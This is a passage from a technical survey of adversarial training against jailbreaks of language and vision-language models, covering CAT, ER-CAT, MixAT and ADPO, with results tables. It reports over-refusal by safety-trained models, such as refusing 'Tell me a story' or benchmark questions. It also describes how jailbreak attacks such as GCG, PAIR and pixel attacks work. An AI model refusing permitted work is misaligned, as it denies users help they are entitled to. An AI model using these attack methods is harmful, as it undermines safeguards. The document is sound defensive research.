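The difference between the l-infinity and per-token l2 balls is modest when the gradient is spread across many coordinates. For a token with gradient g, the formulas for the ascent step give the attack a gain of about ε‖g‖₁ in the l-infinity ball and 64ε‖g‖₂ in the l2 ball. If the coordinates of g are normally distributed, the l-infinity attack gains about 80% as much as the l2 attack. The l2 attack's advantage is larger when a few coordinates dominate the gradient.

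A Frobenius ball makes a bigger difference because it lets the attack concentrate the whole perturbation on a few tokens. A movement of 15.36 is about 14 times the length of an average text token, enough to replace one, and 38% of the length of an average visual token. This matters for images because their content is unevenly distributed across tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that fewer than 7% of visual tokens carried meaning that could be tied to something in the picture. If the same held for LLaVA-1.5, about 40 tokens would matter most, and a Frobenius attack could move each of them by 2.4 instead of 0.64.

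The same epsilon can therefore impose very different constraints. An l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around each token lets the token move almost 13 times as far as an l2 ball of radius 0.05, despite its smaller radius.

### Does the ball cover pixel attacks?

If the ball contains every change in the embeddings that a pixel attack can cause, and the model behaves well throughout the ball, then the pixel attack must fail. For a pixel perturbation η, the change in the visual tokens is

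$$\Delta = P(\phi(x+\eta)) - P(\phi(x)),\qquad \|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{pixel}}$$

An l-infinity ball covers the attack only if no coordinate of Δ exceeds ε for any allowed η.

Small pixel changes can produce large changes in what the language model receives. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 7B at a pixel radius of 2/255, its captioning score fell from 115.5 to 4.0 and its accuracy on questions about images fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. At 4/255, accuracy was zero. The attack reaches the language model only through the visual tokens, so those tokens must have moved far enough to change nearly every answer. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which studies defences applied while a model is in use, also found that attacked image features had the lowest cosine similarity to clean features and the greatest l2 distance from them.

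An ε of 0.01 is probably too small to cover such attacks. If a pixel attack turned an average LLaVA-1.5 visual token by ten degrees, the token would move by at least 6.9 in l2 norm, and at least one coordinate would change by 0.11, eleven times the radius. A developer can check this by attacking a sample of images, passing the clean and attacked versions through the encoder and projector, and comparing the largest coordinate of Δ with ε. The check gives only a lower bound on the radius needed, because a stronger attack might move the tokens further.

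An epsilon-ball large enough to cover a pixel attack also contains many points that the attack can't reach, because pixel changes spread unevenly over embedding space, even after a single linear layer. *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to pixels and measured it after the layer that turns image patches into vectors. The variance in the noisiest direction was 8.4 times that in the quietest, compared with 1.15 times for noise added directly to the embeddings. The noise in this test was random, whereas an attacker chooses the direction, and the encoder's later layers can further distort the region that pixel changes reach.

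A ball that contains a stretched shape must extend as far in every direction as the shape does in its longest one. The directions that a small pixel attack can reach span at most about a seventh of the embedding space's dimensions, because visual tokens hold about seven times as many numbers as the pixels. Some of the training therefore goes into resisting inputs that no image can produce.

Schlarmann and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by training the image encoder so that pixel attacks move its output less. Their loss is

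$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ_Org is the original encoder. The ball here is around the pixels, and the embedding distance is the quantity that training reduces. They also prove that the encoder's cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most twice the l2 shift divided by the embedding's length. This gives an embedding distance some meaning, and the distance again counts only in proportion to the length of the vector.

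### Does the ball reach other words?

A small epsilon-ball around a text token can contain another token only if their embeddings are very similar. Two vectors of length m with cosine similarity c are m√(2(1 − c)) apart. At the average text norm of 1.08, unrelated words whose vectors are roughly perpendicular are about 1.5 apart. An l-infinity radius of 0.01 allows a distance of at most 0.64, so another word could be inside the ball only if its cosine similarity were above 0.82 and every coordinate matched to within 0.01. For an l2 radius of 0.05, the similarity would have to exceed 0.998.

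The ball also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it cannot contain a request with an adversarial suffix attached. A perturbation within the ball also cannot turn an image embedding into a text embedding. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that distances between image and text embeddings in LLaVA were more than 30 times the distances between text embeddings. At the average norms above, a visual token and a text token must be at least 39 apart.

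The ball around a request thus contains almost no usable text except the request itself. Training on perturbations inside the ball still helps against attacks made of real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues compared versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and found a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG suffixes. This shows that the two kinds of robustness can move together, but the result comes from a single model family, so they may not always do so.

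Paraphrases are a harder case, and *MixAT* (2025) deals with them by moving the ball. It first rewrites a harmful request persuasively, then searches an l2 ball around the rewritten version:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here 𝓡(x) is the set of rewrites. The same study also trained a version on unperturbed rewrites and on perturbations of the original request, without combining the two. On Llama-3-8B, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded for 82.5% of requests after ordinary continuous adversarial training, 37.5% after training on rewrites and perturbations separately, and 25% after training on balls around the rewrites. The last two figures differ by five of the 40 test requests. Most of the improvement came from including the rewrites, though centring the ball on them may have helped further.

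### A theory of why it works

Fu and Wang explain mathematically how robustness to perturbed embeddings could carry over to real inputs, using a much simpler model and task. Each prompt contains N worked examples, each pairing an input vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, followed by a query vector. The hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to the query. This is in-context learning because the model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

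The model is a linear transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. An embedding matrix W first maps each input from d₀ coordinates to d. During training, the adversary perturbs the embedding of every worked example within an l2 ball of radius ε to make the prediction as wrong as possible. At test time, the adversary changes the raw inputs of the last M examples, each by at most ρ in l2 norm, to imitate a jailbreak suffix.

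Fu and Wang could not solve this min-max problem exactly. They replaced the training loss with an upper bound made of four terms, one for the error on clean prompts and three that grow with ε, and solved the new problem in closed form. The solution contains the matrix

$$\big(W\,\Gamma_N\Lambda\,W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}$$

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs and Γ_N is a matrix that depends on Λ and N. Adding a multiple of the identity before inverting is also what ridge regression does to keep its predictions from depending too heavily on any one direction in the data. Training with a larger ε has a similar damping effect here.

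Their main theorem bounds the error 𝓡 under the test-time attack:

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound describes an attack in the input space, but it falls as the training radius ε grows. It rises if some singular values are very large or the smallest is very small.

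The proof assumes that the inputs and task weights are normally distributed, that training starts from a symmetric point with most of the attention weights at zero, and that it follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also requires the embedding to have no more coordinates than the input (d ≤ d₀).

The theorem's bound never approaches zero, because the 𝒪(1) term doesn't shrink, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The singular values may also change when the model trains with a different ε. The benefit depends on ε⁴. If every singular value were 1, a radius of 1 would halve the first term, but a radius of 0.05, which Fu and Wang use in their experiments, would lower it by less than a thousandth of a percent. Real embedding matrices have other singular values and the notation hides constants, but the formula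 alone doesn't explain why such a small radius works so well in practice.

Experiments don't clearly establish how the radius affects robustness and utility. Fu and Wang used a fixed radius. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it on Gemma, but their main text reports more robustness and less utility at larger radii, and their appendix describes the opposite trend.

### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang used the theorem to design a variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT). Embedding-regularised CAT, or ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values:

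$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the mean singular value, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Pulling the singular values together lowers the large ones and raises the small ones, and both changes reduce the bound.

Six text-only models were trained with an l2 radius of 0.05 around each token and tested with six jailbreak attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks. Utility is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older model, Davinci003.

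| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Utility, original | Utility, CAT | Utility, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
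| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT preserved much more utility on Vicuna and Mistral, but slightly more attacks succeeded. On Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 it stopped more attacks and lost a little utility. It did not help on Gemma, and on Llama-3.1 it reduced utility by 16 points without improving average robustness. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off, which fits the results on four of the six models.

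Even those gains are hard to attribute to the penalty, because the adversarial loss had a weight of 0.5 in the CAT runs and 0.1 in the ER-CAT runs, and a lower weight could by itself preserve utility. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 made little consistent difference on the two models Fu and Wang tried. They suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the change by normalising the gradients, but the penalty may also contribute little.

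### From text to images

Several parts of the theory fail for visual tokens, including the condition d ≤ d₀, which requires an embedding to have no more coordinates than its input. This is reasonable for text if each input token is treated as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, since vocabularies have tens of thousands of items and embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. But an image patch in LLaVA-1.5 has 588 colour values and becomes a visual token with 4,096 coordinates, so d > d₀.

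The theory also assumes that the embedding is linear. If its matrix has largest singular value σ_max, an input change of length ρ changes the embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, whatever the input. An image encoder is a deep nonlinear network, so the amount it stretches a change varies from image to image, and a pixel attack searches for the directions in which it stretches most. The theorem also uses a single radius and assumes that the embeddings share a common scale, but LLaVA-1.5's visual token embeddings are on average 37 times as long as its text token embeddings.

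ER-CAT's penalty doesn't affect visual tokens directly, because they bypass the text embedding matrix. An equivalent for images would have to limit how much the encoder and projector amplify small pixel changes. Schlarmann and colleagues' loss does something close to this for the encoder, but they compute it only on CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, and it leaves the projector unchanged.

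## How are the radius, step size and number of steps chosen?

A developer must choose the radius ε, the step size α and the number of ascent steps K before training starts. Theory gives little help. For instance, Fu and Wang's bound always improves as ε increases, so it doesn't give a best value. In practice, developers tune all three by trial and error.

The table below lists published settings. VILLA comes from Gan and colleagues, CAT from Xhonneux and colleagues, SafeMLLM from Yin and colleagues, ADPO from Weng and colleagues, and FARE, which defends the image encoder, from Schlarmann and colleagues. The row for latent adversarial training comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images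 and instructions into robot movements. A dash marks a number missing from the method's description.

| Method | What changes | Norm | Radius | Step size | Steps | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Word embeddings | Frobenius | 0.01 to 0.6, by task | 0.005 to 0.15 | 2 or 3 | RoBERTa-large |
| VILLA | Image features or word embeddings | Frobenius | — | 0.0005 to 0.1, by task | 3 | UNITER |
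| CAT | Token embeddings | l2, per token | 0.05 to 0.1 of mean embedding length | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 | Five text-only models, 2B to 7B |
| Latent adversarial training | Hidden activations | l2 | — | — | — | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B |
| SafeMLLM | Extra vectors around the question | None | None | — | — | MiniGPT-v4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA |
| ADPO, image version | Pixels | lp, p left open | — | — | — | LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, 7B |
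| ADPO, latent version | Hidden activations | None written | None written | — | — | LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, 7B |
| RobustVLA, outputs | Robot actions | l-infinity | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | π0 |
| RobustVLA, inputs | Camera pixels | l-infinity | 8/255 | 2/255 | 3 | π0 |
| FARE | Pixels | l-infinity | 2/255 or 4/255 | 1/255 | 10 | CLIP |

The notation differs between these papers. In SafeMLLM, ε is the attack's learning rate rather than a radius, K is the number of extra vectors in each block, and M is the number of steps. SafeMLLM has no ball, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the vectors move.

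VILLA's formulas limit the perturbation to a ball, but Gan and colleagues list the step size, the number of steps and a loss weight as the only hyperparameters their method adds, so they may never have tuned a radius. For the larger UNITER model, they used a step size of 0.001 on one question-answering task and 0.1 on another. Three steps can therefore move the image features at most 0.003 from the starting point on the first task and at most 0.3 on the second.

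### Scaling the radius to the model

CAT's radius is the most clearly justified among the embedding-space methods. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average magnitude of a model's token embeddings, because that magnitude differs between models. The fraction was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. An embedding of average magnitude can turn by up to about 3 degrees at 0.05 and 6 degrees at 0.1. However, the paper's list of hyperparameters has 0.3 for Gemma and Phi-3, which would allow 17 degrees.

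Training used ten attack steps for all five models. The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies. MT-Bench scores ordinary conversations out of 10. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

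| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% |
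| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

Training worked well against GCG and AutoDAN on every model, but PAIR still broke Phi-3 and Mistral. The radius doesn't explain this, since Phi-3 had one of the largest relative radii and Mistral one of the smallest. The loss function may matter more. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3 with CAPO, their preference-based algorithm, at a radius of only 0.05, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request. An attack that puts 64 examples of compliance before the request succeeded 17.5% of the time against that model, but never against the version trained with CAT.

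To check whether the attack caused these gains, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without it. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case.

One-step CAPO replaces the ten attack steps with a single step as long as the radius. On Gemma, it lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but it also lowered scores on standard knowledge benchmarks slightly more. The comparison used only forty requests and one attack, GCG, so it can't show that one step is better than ten, but it gives no sign that ten steps were necessary.

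The CAT paper's experiment on the radius is harder to use, because its main text and appendix disagree about the trend. The experiment used seven Gemma models trained with different values of ε and of CAPO's β, which controls how far training pushes the safe and harmful answers apart. In the appendix, as ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, the loss under the GCG attack fell from 14.9 to almost zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose from zero to 0.39. A low loss means that the attack succeeds easily, so by these figures the models became less robust and more useful as the radius grew. CAT's radii worked, but because of this disagreement the experiment doesn't reliably show how other values would perform.

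### Cost and over-refusal in CAT

CAT was also faster than R2D2 in wall-clock time. It took 3.2 seconds per weight update of Mistral on a single A100 processor, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2. Because R2D2's batches were four times as large, CAT was about 120 times faster per example. At those speeds, CAT's 780 updates would take about 42 minutes and R2D2's 2,000 updates about 36 days.

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the 40 harmless requests to expose over-refusal triggered by a request's phrasing instead of its content. Harmful training requests tend to be blunt commands such as "Tell me how to...", so a model can learn to refuse that phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". It answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Most models trained with CAT answered far more, although Phi-3 refused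 about a third.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they are often run without the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message in normal use. With the template on, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and the R2D2 model refused 308. The original Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral refused none. A developer who tunes ε on benchmarks run without the template could therefore pick a radius that makes the deployed model refuse too often.

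Later work, such as *MixAT* and ER-CAT, has mostly changed other parts of the training method rather than how the radius is set. Yin and colleagues trained the language models inside six vision-language models with CAT and then reconnected the image encoders. The average success rate of ImgJP, the image attack described earlier, fell from 64% to 20%, even though training had perturbed only text embeddings.

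### Fitting the steps to the radius

If the ascent steps are too short, the perturbation never gets near the edge of the ball and ε has no effect. For an attack that starts at the centre, the total distance Kα must be at least ε. A random start may lie on the far side of the ball, in which case the attack has to cross the full width of 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used a rule that leaves some slack:

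$$\alpha=\frac{2.5\,\epsilon}{K}$$

If the step size is 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, where ε is the radius, the steps total 2.5ε, enough to cross the ball and still move along its boundary. With ten steps, each is a quarter of the radius, which matches FARE's step of 1/255 at a radius of 4/255.

Much longer steps can make the attack miss better points inside the ball. In an l-infinity ball, a sign step of 2ε or more sends every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to a face of the box, wherever it was before, so the attack can only jump between corners.

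Several published settings do not follow the rule. In *FreeLB*, Kα was smaller than ε on five of nine tasks. The paper notes that the perturbation can still reach the boundary from a random start, but this is unlikely. *FreeLB* scales its starting points as VILLA does, and because these have thousands of coordinates, their length is almost always close to ε/√3, or 0.58ε. On three of the tasks, the steps could add at most 0.30ε to 0.38ε, so the perturbation would nearly always stay inside the ball and the projection would do nothing.

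RobustVLA's image attack takes three steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. If the random start is uniform and the gradient signs don't change, only 37.5% of the colour values can reach the edge of the ball.

When a method combines sign steps with an l2 ball, as CAT does, the distance the attack can cover depends on each step's Euclidean length, α√d. For Llama-2-7B, where d = 4,096 and α = 0.0001, each step has length 0.0064 and ten steps cover 0.064. If its token embeddings are about as long as those of LLaVA-1.5, which average 1.08, the radius is about 0.054 and the attack can just reach the boundary from the centre. Omitting the factor √d = 64 would give a total of 0.001, about a fiftieth of the radius.

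### What more steps buy

Extra steps bring the perturbation closer to the worst case in the ball. With CAT's mix of harmful and ordinary data, they add fairly little computation, since a group of eight examples takes 20 passes with one step, 24 with three and 38 with ten.

A short attack during training can leave weaknesses that a longer one finds. *FreeLB* trained models with three-step attacks and tested them with attacks of up to 2,000 steps. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the longer attack raised the loss of a model trained with standard three-step PGD by a median of 0.0128, about twenty times the median increase of 0.0006 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. On two other tasks, PGD training made the loss more stable, so three steps were sometimes enough.

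Models trained with one-step attacks can also lose their robustness abruptly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that image classifiers could be trained with single steps of 1.25ε from a random start. On small colour photographs with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, this gave about 46% accuracy under a 50-step attack, close to what much slower PGD training achieved. But if the step was too large or training ran too long, accuracy under PGD could fall to almost zero within a single pass through the data. Accuracy against the one-step attack kept rising, so that measure alone did not reveal the failure.

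Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to curvature in the loss, as Cevher does. A random start doesn't prevent this. They found that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller, which postpones the failure to larger radii. Their remedy penalises the model when the gradient at the original input x points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball:

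$$1-\cos\!\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

A value near zero means one gradient is a good guide to the whole ball. The penalty needs extra gradient computations, so taking only one step saves less computation.

The one-step experiment on Gemma didn't show such a collapse. Its short training run may have protected the model, as may its use of low-rank adapters, which change the model less than full training does. The experiment also measured success only with GCG, not with a multi-step attack on the embeddings, which reveals catastrophic overfitting most directly. A developer who uses one step can run a ten-step attack on a small held-out batch every few dozen updates, and stop or return to an earlier checkpoint if the gap between the one-step and ten-step attacks suddenly widens.

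### Can a small radius protect against larger disturbances?

Guo and colleagues found that small perturbations in training gave robustness to larger noise at test time. They advise against large radii and recommend using any spare computation for more PGD steps. Their best evidence comes from perturbing a robot's actions within an l-infinity ball on a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They average the noise results over five kinds of disturbance, including sudden spikes of size 1 in individual action values.

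| Training radius | Success without noise | Average success under action noise |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.015 | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.03 | 95.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.06 | 93.9% | 53.2% |

The smallest radius, 0.03, gave most of the benefit. Doubling it to 0.06 did not improve success under noise and lowered success without noise by 1.6 points. Training at the 0.03 radius raised success under the spikes from 51.7% to 59.7%, even though the spikes were over 30 times as large as that radius.

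The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the test noise was random or fixed in advance, whereas an attacker looks for the direction in which the model is weakest. Robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to such an attacker. Guo and colleagues also perturbed actions and pixels, not embeddings. Their advice on steps is plausible but less well supported, because their ablation varied the radius while keeping the number of steps at three.

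### A procedure for choosing the settings

These studies suggest choosing the settings for a vision-language model by first measuring its embeddings. The developer runs a sample of ordinary images and questions through the model, records the length of every visual token and text embedding, and expresses the radius as a fraction ρ of the typical length in each modality. The values below use the mean lengths that Li and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5. The l-infinity radii are the l2 radii divided by 64, so that a token can move equally far in either ball.

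| ρ | Text, l2 | Visual, l2 | Text, l-infinity | Visual, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.027 | 1.0 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.0008 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 4.0 | 0.0017 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.216 | 8.0 | 0.0034 | 0.125 |

Of these values, only ρ = 0.2 gives a radius large enough to cover a pixel attack that rotates an average visual token by ten degrees. A single radius also treats visual tokens unevenly, because in LLaVA-1.5 a radius of 2.0 is 20% of the norm of the shortest visual token and 0.2% of the norm of the longest. Setting a separate radius of ρ‖hᵢ‖ for each token avoids this, but allows very large perturbations to the longest tokens.

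The developer then trains one model for each value of ρ, with α = 2.5ε/K for an l-infinity ball. For sign steps in an l2 ball, the developer must divide this α by √d. Ten steps is a reasonable start, since CAT and FARE also use ten.

Before comparing the models, it is worth checking that the attack has converged. *FreeLB* did this with 100 random starts, a radius of 1% of the input's Frobenius norm and a step size of 0.005, and the attacks all reached nearly the same loss. A check that takes less compute is to plot the attack's loss after each step for a few dozen held-out requests. If the loss is still rising at step K, or a 100-step attack reaches a much higher loss, the model has trained against a weaker adversary than its radius allows, and K or α should be increased. The check must be repeated for each radius, because a larger ball is harder to search.

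The choice between the trained models is a trade-off between attack success and performance on ordinary tasks, best seen by plotting one against the other. Assogba and colleagues have a simple rule for picking a point on such a curve, which they used for defences that can be adjusted after training. Applied to the radius, it becomes

$$\epsilon^*=\arg\max_{\epsilon}\ \text{safety}(\epsilon)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_j^{\text{orig}}-U_j(\epsilon)\le v\ \text{ for every benchmark } j$$

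where U_j is the score on benchmark j, U_j^orig is the original model's score, and v is the largest loss the developer will accept on any of them. Since the limit applies to each benchmark separately, a good average can't conceal a collapse on one. The benchmarks should include harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, with the chat template on. Adversarial training is expensive to tune in this way because every new radius means another training run. In their comparison, latent adversarial training was safer than their own best setting on three of four models, but each trained model came with a single, fixed balance between safety and utility.

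The safety score should come from attacks not used in training or tuning. Assogba and colleagues fitted their defence to five jailbreak templates and held out a sixth, along with six attacks that rewrite the request. In CAT's results, for example, a developer who had tuned Mistral on GCG alone would have seen an attack success rate of 17.5% and missed the 77.5% rate for PAIR. The set of requests also has to be large enough to tell candidate settings apart, since a measured rate of 10% on 40 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 23%.

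## Does the method stop jailbreaks of vision-language models?

In published tests, adversarial training cut the success rates of most jailbreaks to a few percent or less. The main evidence comes from two methods that don't quite match projected gradient ascent on embeddings inside an epsilon-ball. The main results for ADPO, by Weng and colleagues, come from perturbing pixels inside a ball, while SafeMLLM, by Yin and colleagues, optimises embeddings without a ball. The SafeMLLM study also includes the closest test of a ball around input embeddings, a baseline that used CAT to train the language models inside six vision-language models.

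### How ADPO works

ADPO (adversary-aware DPO) adds PGD to direct preference optimisation (DPO). It runs PGD while training both the reference model, which DPO uses as its baseline, and the final model.

The reference model trains on images that PGD has altered to provoke compliance, with the toward loss and a utility loss of weight α. The final model then trains on freshly altered images with this loss:

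$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and h is the comparison defined earlier, with the perturbation now applied to the image. The value of h increases as the model's preference for the safe answer over the harmful one grows relative to the reference model's. A larger β keeps the final model closer to the reference.

The training set has 200 harmful examples and 500 ordinary ones. Of the harmful examples, 80 are image-text pairs from HarmBench, 40 are text requests with a blank image, and 80 use pictures of text or images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In most experiments, the safe answer is "Sorry, I can't do that."

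### ADPO's results on LLaVA-1.5

Weng and colleagues tested each model with two white-box image attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. MMPGDBlank optimises a separate image for each request, and VisualAdv optimises one image for all of them. They also used three black-box test sets from the MultiTrust benchmark: jailbreak prompts rendered as pictures, harmful requests that combine an image with text, and jailbreak text with a related image. The table shows attack success rates on the 7B model, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

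| Training | Image per request | One image for all | Prompts as pictures | Image and text combined | Text with related image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 64.5% | 22.2% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 27.1% |
| Direct adversarial training | 17.5% | 20.0% | 3.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| DPO | 33.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| ADPO | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

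Against the per-request attack, ADPO did far better than ordinary DPO on the same harmful examples, with an attack success rate of 0.5% compared with 33.0%. The 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%, which is still far below DPO's. A version that perturbs hidden layers instead of pixels had a success rate of 2.0%.

However, this test closely resembles the training attack. Both use gradients to find an image that makes the harmful answer more likely, and MMPGDBlank's name suggests that it starts from a blank image, as 40 of the training examples do. The result is strong evidence that ADPO stops the kind of attack it trains against, but weaker evidence that it stops other attacks.

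Much of the black-box improvement comes from the training data rather than the adversarial search. Supervised fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of prompts rendered as pictures from 22.2% to 0.5%, probably because the training set contained similar pictures. Averaged over the three black-box sets, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 4.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.4% against Gemini 2 Pro, compared with 0.07% to 2.9% against four ADPO-trained models. This comparison is harder to interpret because the commercial models are now old and there is no reason to think their developers trained them on images made for this kind of test.

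### What ADPO's ablations separate

Two reduced versions of ADPO show what each part contributes. AR-DPO keeps the adversarially trained reference model but runs DPO on clean images. AT-DPO keeps the perturbed images in the DPO loss but uses an ordinary reference model. A further variant, ADPO-CoT, replaces the fixed refusal with a reasoned one. Each table cell gives the success rate of the per-request image attack, then the score out of 100 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images.

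| Model | Original | DPO | AR-DPO | AT-DPO | ADPO | ADPO-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 84.0% / 29.9 | 33.0% / 28.9 | 1.0% / 23.3 | 8.5% / 28.9 | 0.5% / 24.2 | 0.5% / 29.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 48.5% / 43.1 | 7.0% / 38.3 | 8.5% / 38.0 | 3.5% / 38.9 | 0.0% / 37.6 | 1.5% / 42.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 30.0% / 64.7 | 6.0% / 63.6 | 4.0% / 59.5 | 4.5% / 54.1 | 1.5% / 53.9 | 2.5% / 62.5 |
| InternVL2 8B | 65.5% / 59.5 | 33.5% / 59.4 | 22.0% / 56.7 | 19.0% / 56.7 | 9.0% / 55.0 | 7.0% / 58.0 |
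| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.5% / 63.4 | 7.5% / 64.2 | — | — | 1.0% / 56.6 | 1.0% / 61.6 |

The combination stopped more attacks than either part alone on all four models with ablations. Neither part was consistently more important. The adversarial reference model accounted for most of the gain on LLaVA-1.5, but on LLaVA-1.6 it did no better by itself than ordinary DPO.

The versions in the LLaVA-1.5 ablation also differ in their training settings. AR-DPO and ADPO used a β of 0.01 and five passes through the data, while DPO and AT-DPO used a β of 0.1 and ten passes. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference model, which could by itself affect both robustness and helpfulness. The comparison is cleaner on Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, where β was the same for every version, although the number of passes still differed.

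AT-DPO helped little against jailbreak text with a related image. On LLaVA-1.5, these attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time after AT-DPO, almost the same as after ordinary DPO, but only 2.4% of the time after AR-DPO. Weng and colleagues suggest that AT-DPO generalises poorly to text because it perturbs only the image, and that an adversarially trained reference model helps the final model recognise harmful meaning. But the reference model's training also perturbs only the image. The extra round of training may instead make the model refuse more often in general, which would fit AR-DPO's lower MM-Vet score.

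Direct adversarial training minimises log p(y_harm) − log p(y_safe) on the perturbed input, without a reference model. It beat ordinary DPO against the per-request attack on LLaVA-1.5, but not on Qwen2-VL (9.5% versus 6.0% for DPO) or InternVL2 (34.5% versus 33.5%). Weng and colleagues report that it made training unstable and the model's answers worse. The loss has no lower bound, so it probably has the same problem as the away loss in CAT.

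ECSO, a defence that needs no training, did surprisingly well on LLaVA-1.5. It converts unsafe images into text before the model answers, which cut the per-request attack's success rate to 25.0% and slightly raised the MM-Vet score. On InternVL2, the attack still succeeded 42.0% of the time with ECSO, and the number of correct answers on a test of reading text in images fell from 799 to 726 out of 1,000.

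### What ADPO costs

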